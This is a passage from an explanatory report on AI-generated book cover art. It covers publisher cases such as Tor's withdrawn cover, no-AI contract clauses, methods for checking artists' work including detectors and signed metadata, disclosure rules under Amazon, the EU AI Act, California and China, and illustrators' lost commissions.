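| *Gothikana* (Bramble, 2024) | Two Adobe Stock images | Unclear | A TikTok reviewer found the stock listings | Bramble did not comment | Criticism of Tor |
| *Bob the Wizard* (self-published, 2023) | Freelance artist using Midjourney | The artist | Readers matched a Photoshop layer to Midjourney's archives | Prindle replaced it | A second cover for Prindle; the end of the contest |
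| *Obligate Carnivore* and *Angel Train* (Quentin Wilson, 2025) | Design studio using AI tools | The studio; Wilson assumed it | A bookseller told the awards trust | Wilson announced no change | Several weeks' exclusion from the awards |

Only Prindle is known to have replaced a published cover. Fletcher and Snyder replaced theirs before publication. All three controlled their own covers and had no sales team or production department to persuade. Shamy also wanted a new cover but had to ask her publisher for one. Publishers' habits may have changed since these cases, as Tor withdrew a cover in November 2026. However, that cover was commissioned under a contract that forbade AI, and no one has reported that the earlier covers broke such a term.

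In all three Adobe Stock cases, outsiders found the AI label by looking up the image. A designer who had done the same before the cover went to print would probably have seen it, if the label was already there. The same check would not have exposed Prindle's artist, who had an answer for every question until strangers searched Midjourney's archives.

These reactions are weaker evidence about what ordinary readers think. Several of the most prominent critics worked in the trade. Kenney is a novelist, Sparks is an artist, and a bookseller reported the New Zealand covers. @emmaskies is closer to an ordinary reader, and her videos reached a large audience, but view counts don't show whether viewers agreed with her or decided against buying a book. People with a professional stake may well notice AI images sooner than others do, and they have more reason to object.

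The effect on sales is unknown. None of the publishers released figures that would show it, and a drop would be hard to attribute to the cover. A boycott by several thousand people might not noticeably change sales for a bestselling author such as Maas. It could have greatly reduced Shamy's sales, but the publicity could also have greatly increased them, and nobody has shown which effect was stronger. Low ratings on Goodreads probably deter some buyers, though many of the people who leave them in protest were never going to buy the book.

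The six cases can't show how common AI covers are, because a cover that nobody questions leaves no record. Readers caught these images mainly through evidence such as a stock listing, a credit on the back cover or a searchable archive. A designer who generates an image privately and credits nobody leaves no such evidence. Wrong accusations are just as hard to count, since some, like Santora's against Hachette, are never proved or disproved.

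The Ockham awards provide the closest thing to a count. AI had made or helped to make the covers of at least five of the just over 170 books entered that year, or about 3%. These were Wilson's two books and at least one from each of the three publishers who came forward. The figure is a minimum, since it depends on what publishers knew and were willing to admit. It also covers only one small country in 2025, and only books that publishers thought good enough to compete for a literary prize.

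## Can contracts and checks keep AI images off covers?

In November 2026, Tor withdrew the cover of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, a novel by the pair who write as Ilona Andrews. The cover is the hardest case for anyone who hopes contracts will keep AI images off books, because Tor's contracts with both the writers and its artists already had no-AI clauses.

Andrews described what happened in a blog post on 20 November. Tor hired the artist, who sent the art department an ordinary-looking cover sketch. The authors commission a lot of art themselves, and they usually ask for sketches and notice whether the artist can make revisions. They saw no cause for concern in this one. After Tor revealed the cover, readers suspected that AI had made parts of it, so the authors told Tor, asked for proof that a person had made the picture, and waited. They credit Instagram comments by two artists, Markova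 and Zakuga Art, with alerting them to the problem.

Tor then announced that someone had used generative AI on the cover without telling Tor or the authors. It took the design down, said no finished book would use the image, and accepted "full responsibility for the breakdown in our review process". It promised stricter reviews but gave no details. The authors will now request project files for all art they commission themselves, and may also request them for Tor's covers.

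Neither Tor nor the authors explained how Tor established that the picture involved AI. The artist may have admitted it or been unable to produce the files. Other publishers would probably find Tor's method the most useful part of the story, since readers' doubts alone would not have justified dropping an artist.

The contracts did not keep the image off the cover, but they probably made it easier to withdraw than the stock image on *Fractal Noise*, which Tor kept. This time the artist, and arguably Tor, had broken a written term.

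The authors were disappointed by another no-AI term in 2026. They licensed a story to a company that makes vertical dramas (short serials for phones), and the company agreed to their condition that it use human actors and writers and no AI. After announcing the deal, the authors realised how much generative AI the company used in its other productions, and they are now negotiating to end the contract. They blame themselves for not checking those productions first.

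### What a no-AI clause promises

A publisher needs a no-AI clause in both the author's contract and the artist's contract. The clause in the author's contract binds the publisher but not the artist, so without one in the artist's contract, the publisher has promised something its artist never agreed to.

The Authors Guild (2023) first offered writers a contract clause on AI-generated images in June 2023. The current version, in its *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses*, forbids the publisher to use such images for the cover or interior art without the author's "prior express approval". Writers can, according to the Guild, choose the clause from a menu and add it to a new contract or one they have already signed, though publishers are free to refuse.

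The Guild's artwork clause gives authors the right to approve or refuse an AI cover. It makes an exception for designers who use AI as a tool, as long as the artist "has control over the final artwork" and the artwork "substantially comprises human creation". Suppose a designer generates a castle, repaints its towers and paints a queen by hand in front of it. The author could honestly say that AI made most of the picture, while the publisher could honestly reply that the designer controlled it. The Guild's clause on AI-written text suggests 5% as a possible limit. The artwork clause has no figure, and it's hard to see how anyone would measure the AI share of an image.

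The clause also doesn't require the publisher to check anything. An author who wants sketches or project files has to negotiate for them separately.

Artists who use AI may be breaking their contracts even if nobody has mentioned AI. Many publishing contracts contain a warranty, a binding promise that something is true, and a common one is that the person signing is the work's only author. Writer Beware's *Copyright, Contracts, and AI-Generated Material* (2023) argued that a person who submits an AI-generated manuscript can't legitimately sign such a contract, because there are no rights to license, and that doing so might even be fraud. It also argued that the warranty would stop an honest seller from offering work that is part human and part AI. The same argument should apply to cover art, at least in the United States. An explicit clause about AI is still better for the publisher, because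 an artist who painted most of a picture and let AI finish it might sincerely believe that she was its only author.

In principle, an artist who breaks the clause owes the publisher its losses, which could include the fee for a second cover and the cost of a delayed release. Some contracts state this in an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses. But a freelancer who earned $3,500 for a painting probably couldn't cover the losses from a bestseller's delay, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than the publisher would recover. The publisher would also have to prove that the artist used AI, whereas it can take a cover down on much weaker evidence. Tor has not said whether it paid the artist. Self-publishing authors have no publisher to absorb the loss, so Fletcher and Snyder had to turn to their supporters.

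### What publishers allow themselves

In Marketplace's *The publishing industry's AI battle* (2026), the journalist Jane Friedman observed that the biggest publishers all say they use AI for business operations, while also promising to protect human creativity. Hachette Book Group's guidance for authors, *AI Technology And HBG* (2025), distinguishes "operational" uses, which improve its publishing services, from "creative" uses, which replace the work of a human author, designer, illustrator or translator. Operational uses include writing descriptions of pictures for blind readers and resizing images. Hachette says it will avoid creative uses, or at least get the consent of the relevant rights holders first, so it has not ruled them out.

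The line is hard to apply to pictures. Hachette counts making "social media assets" as operational, so an AI-generated image could perhaps appear in an Instagram advertisement for a novel whose cover had to be made by a person.

The guidance also lists what authors may do when they supply art themselves:

| Use of AI | Hachette's rule for authors |
|---|---|
| Removing an object with Photoshop's Content-Aware Fill | Allowed without disclosure |
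| Generating minor or incidental elements of a cover | Allowed without disclosure |
| Turning a photograph into a drawing | Allowed without disclosure, if the photograph's licence permits it |
| Generating content in Photoshop from a text prompt | Not permitted |
| Using AI-generated images from Adobe Stock | Not permitted |

The Adobe Stock rule would have excluded the images that embarrassed Bloomsbury and Bramble. Other rules are harder to reconcile with one another. For example, an author could call a moth in the corner of a cover an incidental element, but would normally have to type a prompt to get it. Hachette also lets authors use software to turn a photograph into a drawing without telling anyone, although some illustrators do this work for a living. Hachette's staff follow separate internal rules, which the guidance describes but doesn't reproduce.

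Wizards of the Coast, the Hasbro subsidiary that publishes the *Dungeons & Dragons* books, wrote its rule on AI art after failing to catch an illustrator's use of AI. In August 2023 fans questioned a picture of an axe-wielding giant in a forthcoming book. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had worked with the illustrator for nearly a decade and hadn't known he had used AI. The illustrator, Ilya Shkipin, said he had used it for "certain details or polish and editing", according to GamesRadar's *Wizards of the Coast says it was unaware of AI art*. The company replaced all the affected pictures online and in later printings.

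*Wizards of the Coast Grapples With Growing AI Distrust* quotes the policy the company restated in December, which bars artists from using generative AI "to create final D&D products". The word "final" seems to leave an artist free to generate twenty compositions, choose one and paint it by hand. The article also gives a commercial reason for the ban. The company earns a lot by licensing its art and can't get copyright in AI images.

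Publishers that ban AI art can still annoy authors and staff by using AI elsewhere. The A.V. Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors* summarises a Wired feature from October 2026 in which employees of Macmillan, Tor's parent company, recalled a welcome party for an office chatbot. Macmillan later dropped the chatbot and is now trying to introduce Google's Gemini, though an executive told Wired that the company's leaders had not directed anyone to use it for any part of the publishing process. This doesn't conflict with Tor's ban on AI art, but it may make the ban less reassuring to illustrators.

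### Sketches and project files

A sketch, the check that failed for Tor, is easy to generate with AI, and even a real one doesn't show how the artist finished the picture. Shkipin's giants started from concept art that another artist had drawn, and AI was used only afterwards, so an art director who asked for drawings would have received genuine ones.

Asking for revisions has also become a weaker test for AI use, because image tools can now change one detail, such as a hat, without altering the rest of the picture.

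A layered project file is better evidence because it contains more to check. Digital painters usually keep the line drawing, flat colours, shadows and highlights on separate layers, and the file may also contain abandoned ideas. The file behind the *Bob the Wizard* cover deceived most people who glanced at it, but one of its layers revealed that the artist had used AI.

Someone faking a convincing project file would have to repaint much of the picture in stages, which would take up most of the time AI had saved. That protection may not last, since software can now split a flat picture into layers. Project files are also useful only to someone who can read them. Andrews admitted being "painfully aware that we lack expertise in this area", though few authors have more experience of commissioning art. A large publisher has art directors who can read the files, but a small press may have to pay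 an outsider.

Covers assembled from stock images are easier to defend than painted ones, because readers can look up the images in a catalogue. In January 2024 readers doubted the cover of an Andrews audiobook, *Magic Gifts*. Ilona (2024) replied in *AI Usage* by naming the source of each picture she had combined in Photoshop: a model from the library Neostock, and a background and a Viking from Adobe. Readers could look up all three, as they had done with the stock covers from Tor and Bloomsbury.

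### Expert eyes and extra fingers

The two artists who commented on the Andrews cover were right, which is encouraging because Instagram comments cost a publisher nothing. But people who look for AI in a picture usually look for mistakes, and human artists make mistakes too.

In June 2026 fans noticed that a soldier in new art for the game *Warhammer 40,000* had too many fingers, which is probably the best-known sign of an AI image. The game's publisher, Games Workshop, blamed sloppy human work, according to Zwiezen (2026) in *Warhammer 40K Space Marine Art Wasn't Created Using AI, Says Game Workshop*.

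The illustrated edition of George R. R. Martin's *A Feast for Crows* drew similar complaints in November 2025. Gizmodo repeated a list of oddities that included mismatched limbs, strange faces, a crucifix in a world without Christianity, and a crown on a lord who was never king. Martin's art director, Golden (2025), replied on his blog in *FFC art accusations* that the artist worked digitally but had "expressed unequivocally that no AI was used". Nobody has settled the matter. The crown and the crucifix suggest that the pictures were made without close knowledge of the novel, which would fit either an image model or a hurried illustrator working from a brief. Everyone who approved the pictures also missed the errors.

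Experts disagree even about the same image. On 10 November 2026 a Reddit user accused Paizo, publisher of the role-playing game *Pathfinder*, of using AI in a forthcoming book, *Feybound*. Carter (2026), in *We are unprepared to contend with AI in tabletop*, described commenters pointing to horses squashed together and chairs with missing legs. A Paizo employee said the flaws came from "squishing the layers together in layout". The artist's contract excluded AI, the artist denied using it, and the art director believed the artist.

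Three graphic designers told Carter that careless work, enlarging a small image too far and merging layers badly could explain most of the supposed evidence, though not all of it. They thought it equally possible that the artist had used one of Photoshop's AI features. That would clear the artist of prompting a whole picture but might still break the contract. The case remains unresolved, though Paizo's art director said the company had caught other artists using AI before, so its trust in this one has some basis.

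Controlled tests suggest that most people are poor at telling AI images from human work. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort difficult portraits into real photographs and Midjourney images. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Judging photographs is different from judging paintings, and the participants took about seven seconds per picture, far less than a suspicious artist spends on a cover. But people misjudge paintings too. In an art-guessing test that *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses, 66% of people thought a person had made an AI picture of a leafy lane, and only 16% recognised a picture of a giant ship as human work.

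Expert artists are better than other people at spotting AI images, according to research summarised in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026), but they have a "skepticism bias" and tend to label unusual or abstract human art as AI. An expert's suspicion therefore justifies asking for the project file, but not cancelling a contract.

### AI-image detectors

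A detector is itself an AI model, trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a person or a machine made a picture. Thakur and colleagues trained five detectors on human paintings and on images from two older generators. The detectors did very well on new images from the same sources, and the best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on human pictures and on AI pictures) of 99.7%. But they mistook many of 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer generator not used in training, for human work.

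The detectors rarely mistook human art for AI art, with error rates from about 0.2% to 8.2% depending on the detector. Even these rates matter to a publisher, because most of the covers it screened would be human-made.

Suppose a large publisher screens 1,000 covers and 30 of them, or 3%, involve AI, which is about the share that came to light at the Ockham awards. If the detector catches 20 of the 30, ten AI covers would get through. With the lowest false-alarm rate, it would also wrongly flag about two of the 970 covers made without AI, so about 20 of 22 flags would be correct. With the highest rate, it would wrongly flag about 80, and four out of five flagged artists would be innocent.

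Real covers may be harder to judge than the images in these tests. The human pictures were paintings in styles such as Baroque and Impressionism, and the detectors were not tested on modern digital fantasy scenes that an artist had retouched with Photoshop. The "newer" generator dates from 2024, and designers now use much later ones. A publisher can set a detector to require stronger evidence before it flags an image, which reduces false accusations but lets more AI images through. That would be the right choice for judging an individual artist, but it makes the detector of little use for keeping AI images off covers.

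### Signed metadata

Signed metadata is meant to record how a picture is made while the artist is making it. Under C2PA, an open standard that Adobe and other companies support, a camera or editing program can attach a cryptographically signed history to a file. Anyone who later alters the history breaks the signature. In the best case, an art director could open the file and see whether the artist started with a blank canvas or imported a finished picture from an AI tool.

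Signed metadata could help a careful artist prove her case, but it would be much less useful for catching a dishonest one. The record is easily lost, since screenshots don't include it and some programs remove it when they save a copy. Thakur and colleagues warn that signatures and provenance tags may be missing or unreliable on images that people have reposted or edited. A missing record therefore doesn't prove that an artist used AI, especially if she paints in oils or uses old software. Laws that require AI companies to mark their output have the same problem. A signature also wouldn't expose an artist who generated a picture on one screen and copied it by hand on another.

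### What the checks cost honest artists

In December 2023, the YouTuber Taron Pounds posted a video wrongly claiming that AI had made a picture of a dwarf fighter from the forthcoming *Dungeons & Dragons* *Player's Handbook*. Pounds pointed to apparent inconsistencies in the picture and used an AI checker to support the claim. Néstor Ossandón, an established fantasy artist who had joined the #NoAI protest, had painted it. Ossandón said the picture had taken more than two weeks, and shared images of it at several stages from sketch to final painting. Pounds apologised and took the video off public view.

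The system worked in the end, but the artist had kept his early versions and had an art director who could vouch for him, advantages that others may lack. A newcomer who merges layers while working, to save memory or out of habit, might have no early versions to show. Ossandón told ComicBook.com that only its reporter and the art director had asked him about AI, so Pounds had apparently accused him without asking.

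Artists in China have a harsher way to clear their names. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people in a community where fans pay for pictures of anime-style characters. Someone who accuses an artist of using AI can challenge her to an *AI duidu*, a drawing bet. The artist draws a new picture of the accuser's choosing on a livestream, and community members vote on whether she could have made the disputed one without AI. Both sides often deposit money with an intermediary, sometimes two or three times the price of the commission.

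The bet tests drawing skill, but an artist who draws well may still have used AI last month, and a nervous artist may draw badly in front of a hostile audience. Artists won none of the 20 bets that the participants listed. Accusers won ten, the two sides called off eight, and two were still in progress. Shen and colleagues interviewed only three accused artists and caution that their sample may underrepresent cases that went the artist's way, so these results don't show that accusers are usually right or that the votes are rigged. One of the accused, an 18-year-old student, reported cyberbullying to the police after her bet fell through.

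Publishers are unlikely to demand livestreams, but Andrews now intends to vet everyone, including longtime collaborators. "We can no longer vet the artist," Andrews wrote, calling the new practice "so insulting to the artists". The Shkipin case supports this reasoning, since nearly ten years of good work had not protected Wizards of the Coast. Paizo gives more weight to an artist's record, and if its *Feybound* artist is telling the truth, that loyalty has spared an innocent person a good deal of harm.

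Besides being insulting, these checks make more work for artists, who have to save versions, organise files and answer questions, usually without extra pay. A client who receives a layered file also gets more than it bought, because anyone with the layers can move a figure or swap the background without hiring the artist again.

Whether an artist can show her working files depends largely on when the publisher asks. If the contract says she will have to, she can save them as she goes, and a rule that applies to everyone doesn't single her out. If the request first comes after strangers have called her brushwork suspicious, she may have deleted the files months ago. The publisher could also look through the layers on a video call, leaving the file with the artist, and pay her for the extra hour. For a $3,500 painting, that would cost far less than a second cover.

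## Who has to disclose AI-made art, and to whom?

Publishers usually don't have to tell book buyers that a cover involves AI. Companies and governments mostly require disclosure of AI-made art to self-publishing platforms, stock libraries, prize juries, copyright registries or software that reads hidden marks. The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring disclosure to readers. Its labelling law took effect in August 2026, but the European Commission says it doesn't cover images of imaginary creatures such as dragons.

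### What Amazon asks

Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) is Amazon's self-publishing service for e-books and paperbacks. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* require anyone who publishes a new book through KDP, or edits and republishes an old one, to tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images (including the cover) or translations. The rule took effect on 6 September 2023, when Amazon announced it on its forum for KDP users, according to The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*.

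Amazon calls a picture AI-generated if an AI tool created the actual image, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". It calls a picture AI-assisted if a person created it and then used AI to improve it, or used AI only to find ideas. Authors don't have to declare AI-assisted pictures.

An author who generates an image of a castle and spends a week repainting it still has to declare the AI use to Amazon, even though the US Copyright Office might accept the repainting as the author's own work. An illustrator who generates twenty rough compositions, picks one and paints it from scratch doesn't have to declare it, and neither does a photographer who uses AI to erase a lamp post.

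Amazon's rule is easier to apply than the Authors Guild's contract clause, which depends on how much of the finished picture is human creation. Amazon's rule depends mostly on whether a person or a machine made the picture in the first place. It works less well for composites, which are common on covers. If a designer adds a generated dragon to a real photograph of a castle, only part of the picture is machine-made. Amazon doesn't discuss this case, so the safe course is to disclose the dragon as AI-generated.

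Amazon holds authors responsible for following its guidelines and makes no exception for those whose designers didn't tell them about using AI. M.V. Prindle, whose artist denied using Midjourney on the *Bob the Wizard* cover, could have unknowingly given Amazon a false answer. Amazon says it enforces its guidelines with machine learning, other automation and human reviewers. It may ask an author for more information, and it can reject or remove a book, though the author can appeal. It doesn't explain how it would recognise an undeclared AI cover.

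Amazon's guidelines require authors to "inform us" of AI-generated content but don't mention telling shoppers. *KDP AI Rules 2026*, a guide for self-publishing authors from Self Pub Hub, says that Amazon has no public badge for such content yet. The guide is a weak source, but its claim is consistent with Amazon's guidelines. Amazon therefore probably has the best record of which self-published books have AI covers, at least where authors answered honestly, but shoppers can't see it.

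The duty also applies only to books published "through KDP". A large publisher that sells its books to Amazon as it would to any other shop doesn't appear to have to disclose AI use to Amazon. Bramble, for example, would not have had to declare the two AI stock images on the cover of *Gothikana* in 2024, though an author who reissued a novel through KDP with the same cover would have.

### A yes or no at the distributor

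IngramSpark prints and distributes books for self-publishing authors and small presses. The author Mohr reported in a 2026 blog post that it treats the cover as part of a book's content and accepts only a yes or no answer on whether the book is AI-generated. A novelist who wrote every word but generated the cover with AI would therefore have to declare the book AI-generated. Mohr gives this as one reason for refusing to use AI covers.

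A yes-or-no question also gives authors a reason to lie. A novelist who admits to using an AI-made cover is put in the same category as someone who generated an entire novel, and probably wouldn't be caught for keeping quiet about it.

Mohr also reports that Draft2Digital, another distributor, refuses content generated entirely by AI unless a person has edited it extensively. Mohr found no mention of covers there but assumes they count because Draft2Digital distributes its printed books through Ingram, but the two companies can define content differently. Mohr is mistaken about Amazon, whose guidelines do name covers, so an author should check the current upload form before relying on Mohr's account of IngramSpark.

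### Labels in the stock library

A designer who licenses a stock image relies on the uploader to have told the library whether it was made with AI. The big libraries chose different rules in late 2022. Adobe Stock accepts AI images but requires uploaders to label them, and buyers can filter them out of their searches. Getty Images stopped accepting AI images. Shutterstock barred contributors from uploading them, while selling images made with its own AI generator.

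A ban or a labelling rule protects buyers only if uploaders obey it. Adobe's approach at least lets honest uploaders sell AI images openly.

But the label is attached to the listing and goes no further unless the designer passes it on. Bloomsbury's credit to Adobe Stock identified the source of the picture but not what the listing said. A publisher could easily fix this by having designers save a copy of the listing when they license a picture. The copy would also show whether the label was there at the time.

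### Juries, registries and human-authored marks

Some disclosure requirements apply only when a publisher enters a prize or registers a copyright. The Ockham awards asked entrants to confirm that they understood a rule against AI illustrations, and the US Copyright Office requires applicants to declare AI material when they register a cover.

Writers' organisations have tried to reach readers directly with voluntary marks for human-written books. In January 2025 the Authors Guild introduced its Human Authored certification, which authors can put on a book after declaring that a person wrote it. The Guild relies on the author's word, and it allows AI for small jobs such as checking spelling. The Society of Authors, its British counterpart, has a similar mark.

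These marks apply only to the writing, so a novel could carry one on a cover that a designer made with Midjourney. A reader who sees "Human Authored" next to a generated face might reasonably assume that it applies to the face too. A mark would have reassured readers that Stephanie Johnson wrote *Obligate Carnivore* without indicating how the cat on its cover was made.

A practical reason to leave the cover out is that authors, who know how they wrote their books, often don't know how their covers were made. Their publishers may not know either.

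### Europe's hidden marks

The disclosure rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, although late amendments delayed other parts of the Act. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt. According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?*, it made one change to the timing of Article 50. Companies whose generative tools were already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output. That date has passed, so the whole article is in force.

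Companies that provide image generators have the first duty that matters for covers. They must mark every generated picture in a form software can read, and make sure people can detect the mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) allow watermarks, metadata or other methods. The marks can be invisible. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they offer their tools there.

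A generated picture has to be marked whether it shows a dragon or a politician. Minor editing is exempt. According to the European Commission, a tool that fills in extra pixels to change a picture's proportions need not mark the result. This seems to cover a designer who extends the sky to make room for a title. A tool that inserts a new object has to mark the result if the object changes the picture's meaning. A picture that mixes human and generated material also needs a mark if the AI's part goes beyond standard editing.

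Publishers have no duties under this rule but may gain the most from it. Toolmakers must also give people who come across their pictures a way to detect that they are AI-made, with results a person can understand. An art director could use it to check an illustrator's file before approving it. Unlike the detectors described earlier, this check looks for a deliberately placed mark, so it should lead to far fewer false accusations against painters.

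Checking for watermarks will still miss a lot of AI-made art. Until there is a common standard for detecting them, each company may use its own detection tool, so an art director might have to try several. Providers of open-source image generators have to mark their output, but someone who publishes only a model, rather than a complete system, does not. An artist who runs such a model on a home computer could produce pictures with no mark. Toolmakers also don't have to record a picture's full history, so a mark may show that AI was involved without showing whether it made the whole picture or only part of it.

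A printed cover also can't carry the metadata in an image file. A watermark hidden in the pixels might survive in a reader's photograph of the cover, but that isn't reliable. The cover image on a shop's website is a better place to check, provided neither the designer nor the shop has removed the mark.

### Why a dragon needs no label

Article 50 also requires a visible label on deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

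In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "existing" more broadly than the word's ordinary meaning, to cover anything that could plausibly exist or have existed in the past. An invented woman who looks like a real person therefore qualifies. The Commission excludes things that defy physics or biology and can't mislead anyone, such as dragons, people flying unaided and elephants driving cars. Another of its examples is a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, which suggests that a dragon over a real city would be exempt too.

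The maker of the AI tool must therefore put a hidden mark in a cover image of an invented dragon, but nobody has to label it visibly. Under the same guidelines, AI-generated fantasy novels fall outside the separate duty to label certain AI-written texts. A publisher could therefore sell a wholly AI-generated fantasy novel, including its dragon cover, without Article 50 requiring it to tell readers that AI was used.

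Dinosaurs are a harder case because they did exist. A photorealistic AI-generated *Tyrannosaurus* on a children's book about fossils could be a deepfake if young readers might take it for a real photograph or an accurate reconstruction. When children or others who are easier to mislead are likely to see a picture, the Commission tells companies to take them into account.

Whether a picture of ordinary people or animals counts as a deepfake depends mainly on whether the audience would take it to be authentic. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* points out that this makes "deepfake" much wider than its everyday meaning, because the company using the AI need not intend to deceive anyone. The Commission considers a photorealistic picture more likely to qualify, but it doesn't treat realism as decisive and also looks at where the picture appears and what people there expect.

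It's unclear whether the woman with closed eyes on the cover of *The Stricken* counts as a deepfake. Readers of a novel arguably don't expect its cover to be true or care whether the woman exists. But many covers use photographs of models, so a reader could easily believe a real woman posed for this one. The Commission's guidelines support both arguments. They exempt generated backgrounds in ordinary film production because audiences don't expect those to be real, but they say that fully generated actors probably do give a false appearance. A face that fills most of a cover is more like the actor than the background, so a cautious publisher should treat it as a deepfake. A painted-looking face is much less likely to count as one.

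These guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. No court appears to have considered a book cover yet.

### The publisher that didn't know

If a cover counts as a deepfake, the "deployer" has to label it, and that may not be the publisher. The deployer is whoever uses the AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The publisher is the deployer if a staff designer generates the picture, or if a freelancer operates the tool on the publisher's behalf and under its control.

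The European Commission says that a company that only commissions work, without deciding whether or how AI is used, is not a deployer. Its example is a company that hires an advertising agency, but the same reasoning applies to a publisher that hires an illustrator. The illustrator who chose to use AI would have to make sure the picture carried a label, which an artist hiding the AI use from the publisher would not do.

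A publisher that licenses an AI-made stock image receives someone else's output and doesn't operate the tool, so the uploader is the deployer. The Commission encourages companies further down the supply chain to keep any label they receive, but Article 50 doesn't require them to. If the rule had been in force earlier, it would probably not have required Tor, Bloomsbury, CamCat or Bramble to tell readers anything about their stock images. Most of the covers that readers complained about would have been outside the rule for the same reason.

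The gap is understandable, because a company that didn't use AI itself may not know that someone else did. But it means that a publisher that asks no questions has fewer duties than one that openly uses an AI tool. An alternative would be to make publishers responsible for labelling AI-made work once they know, or should know, how it was made.

Self-publishing authors who generate their own covers are usually deployers, because the Commission treats any activity that regularly earns money as professional. Living outside the EU doesn't exempt an author who intends to sell there. Someone who generates a cover for a family memoir and prints ten copies as presents is exempt.

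According to the European Commission's Q&A *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, nobody has to label content generated before 2 August 2026, when the duty began. Large publishers commission covers many months ahead, so most of the covers they released in autumn 2026 were probably finished before that date and so exempt.

National authorities enforce the rule and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, the lower figure is the limit, so an author with an annual turnover of €20,000 could be fined at most €600. Anyone can complain to the authorities, including readers.

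### The lighter rule for fiction

Article 50 relaxes the duty for deepfakes that are part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The deployer still has to disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A thriller cover with an AI-generated face would probably qualify, though there is some doubt because a cover also exists to sell the book. The European Commission says the category should be interpreted strictly and excludes content that is exclusively commercial or informative.

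The rules are stricter for non-fiction. If a picture both informs and entertains, its informative purpose takes precedence and the ordinary rule applies. A biography with a generated "photograph" of its subject at twenty would need a full label, and a true-crime book with a generated picture of the crime scene probably would too. Cookbooks could also need one, because the Commission lists as a deepfake any generated picture that makes a product look better than it really is, and a generated cake on the cover of a baking book comes fairly close to that.

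The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) sets out the details of labelling. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply, and about 190 organisations had done so by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The standard label is an icon with the letters "AI". Under the ordinary rule, a signatory puts it on the picture itself, where people will notice it without looking for it, for instance in the top right corner. The biography would have the icon on its cover.

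For artistic works, signatories can put the icon beside the picture on a website. For physical works, such as films on disc or paintings in a gallery, they can disclose the use of AI at the point of entry or sale. The code's examples don't include printed books, but the closest equivalent for a novel would be a line on the shop's product page and another on the back cover. A note on the copyright page would probably come too late, because people have to be told by the time they first see the picture, and they almost always see the cover before opening the book.

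### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act also places its main duties on toolmakers. Legislators passed it in 2024 and later postponed its start to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 took effect. It covers companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure in each output, offer users a visible one, and provide a free tool that checks whether their system made a given picture. The visible label is optional for users, so an author in California can leave it off a picture of a dragon or a photorealistic face.

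From January 2027 the amended act also requires very large platforms to show users any provenance data they find in a picture. It defines these platforms as social media, file-sharing services, messaging services and search engines. A bookshop's website doesn't obviously fit that definition, but the requirement would apply to a cover that a publisher posts on Instagram.

China requires more of ordinary users. Under its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, people who post AI-generated content on an online platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Companies that provide AI tools must put a hidden label in each file, and a visible one on content that could confuse the public. Platforms must check for hidden labels and warn viewers when they find one or otherwise suspect that content is AI-generated.

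Someone who posts an AI-generated dragon cover on a Chinese platform should declare it, because the duty applies even to images of things that couldn't exist. But the measures govern online services and don't obviously reach printed novels sold in shops. A Chinese reader may therefore learn that the cover is AI-generated from a post advertising the book, but find no mention of it on the book itself.

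### Who must tell whom

The table applies when AI generated the main picture on the cover after these rules took effect and the artist works on commission for the publisher or the author. If a contract forbids AI altogether, disclosing its use does not make the picture acceptable.

| Who has to be told | Trade publisher | Self-publishing author | Commissioned artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Only for books it publishes through KDP | Yes, through KDP | No, but the author needs the facts from her |
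| IngramSpark | Yes, if it uses the service | Yes, if the author uses the service | No |
| Stock library | No, as a buyer | No, as a buyer | Yes, if she uploads the picture to Adobe Stock |
| The other side of a contract | The author, if the contract requires approval of AI art | Usually nobody | The client, if the contract restricts AI |
| Prize jury | If the conditions of entry ask | If the conditions of entry ask | No, but the entrant needs the facts from her |
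| US Copyright Office | If it registers the cover | If the author registers the cover | If she registers the picture |
| EU readers, for an invented dragon | No | No | No |
| EU readers, for a realistic person | Probably, if its staff generated the picture or it directed the use of AI | Probably, if the author generated the picture | Probably, if using AI was her own decision |
| Chinese online platforms | If it posts the cover there | If the author posts the cover there | If she posts the picture there |
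| Software that reads hidden marks | No, the toolmaker adds the mark | No, the toolmaker adds the mark | No, the toolmaker adds the mark |

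## What do illustrators report about lost commissions and income?

In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators (AOI), a British trade body, 46% of the 549 respondents said they had lost work because a client used generative AI instead, up from 32% in 2025. The true share among all British illustrators is probably lower, because people who have lost work have more reason to respond. Some of the rise is probably real, though it's hard to say how much.

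Most of what is known about lost commissions comes from surveys of illustrators. Art directors who generate an image don't normally tell the illustrator they would otherwise have hired. Researchers can count some jobs directly using freelance marketplaces and employment records, but they have to rely on illustrators to report that a client sent them an AI image to copy.

### The 2026 survey of British illustrators

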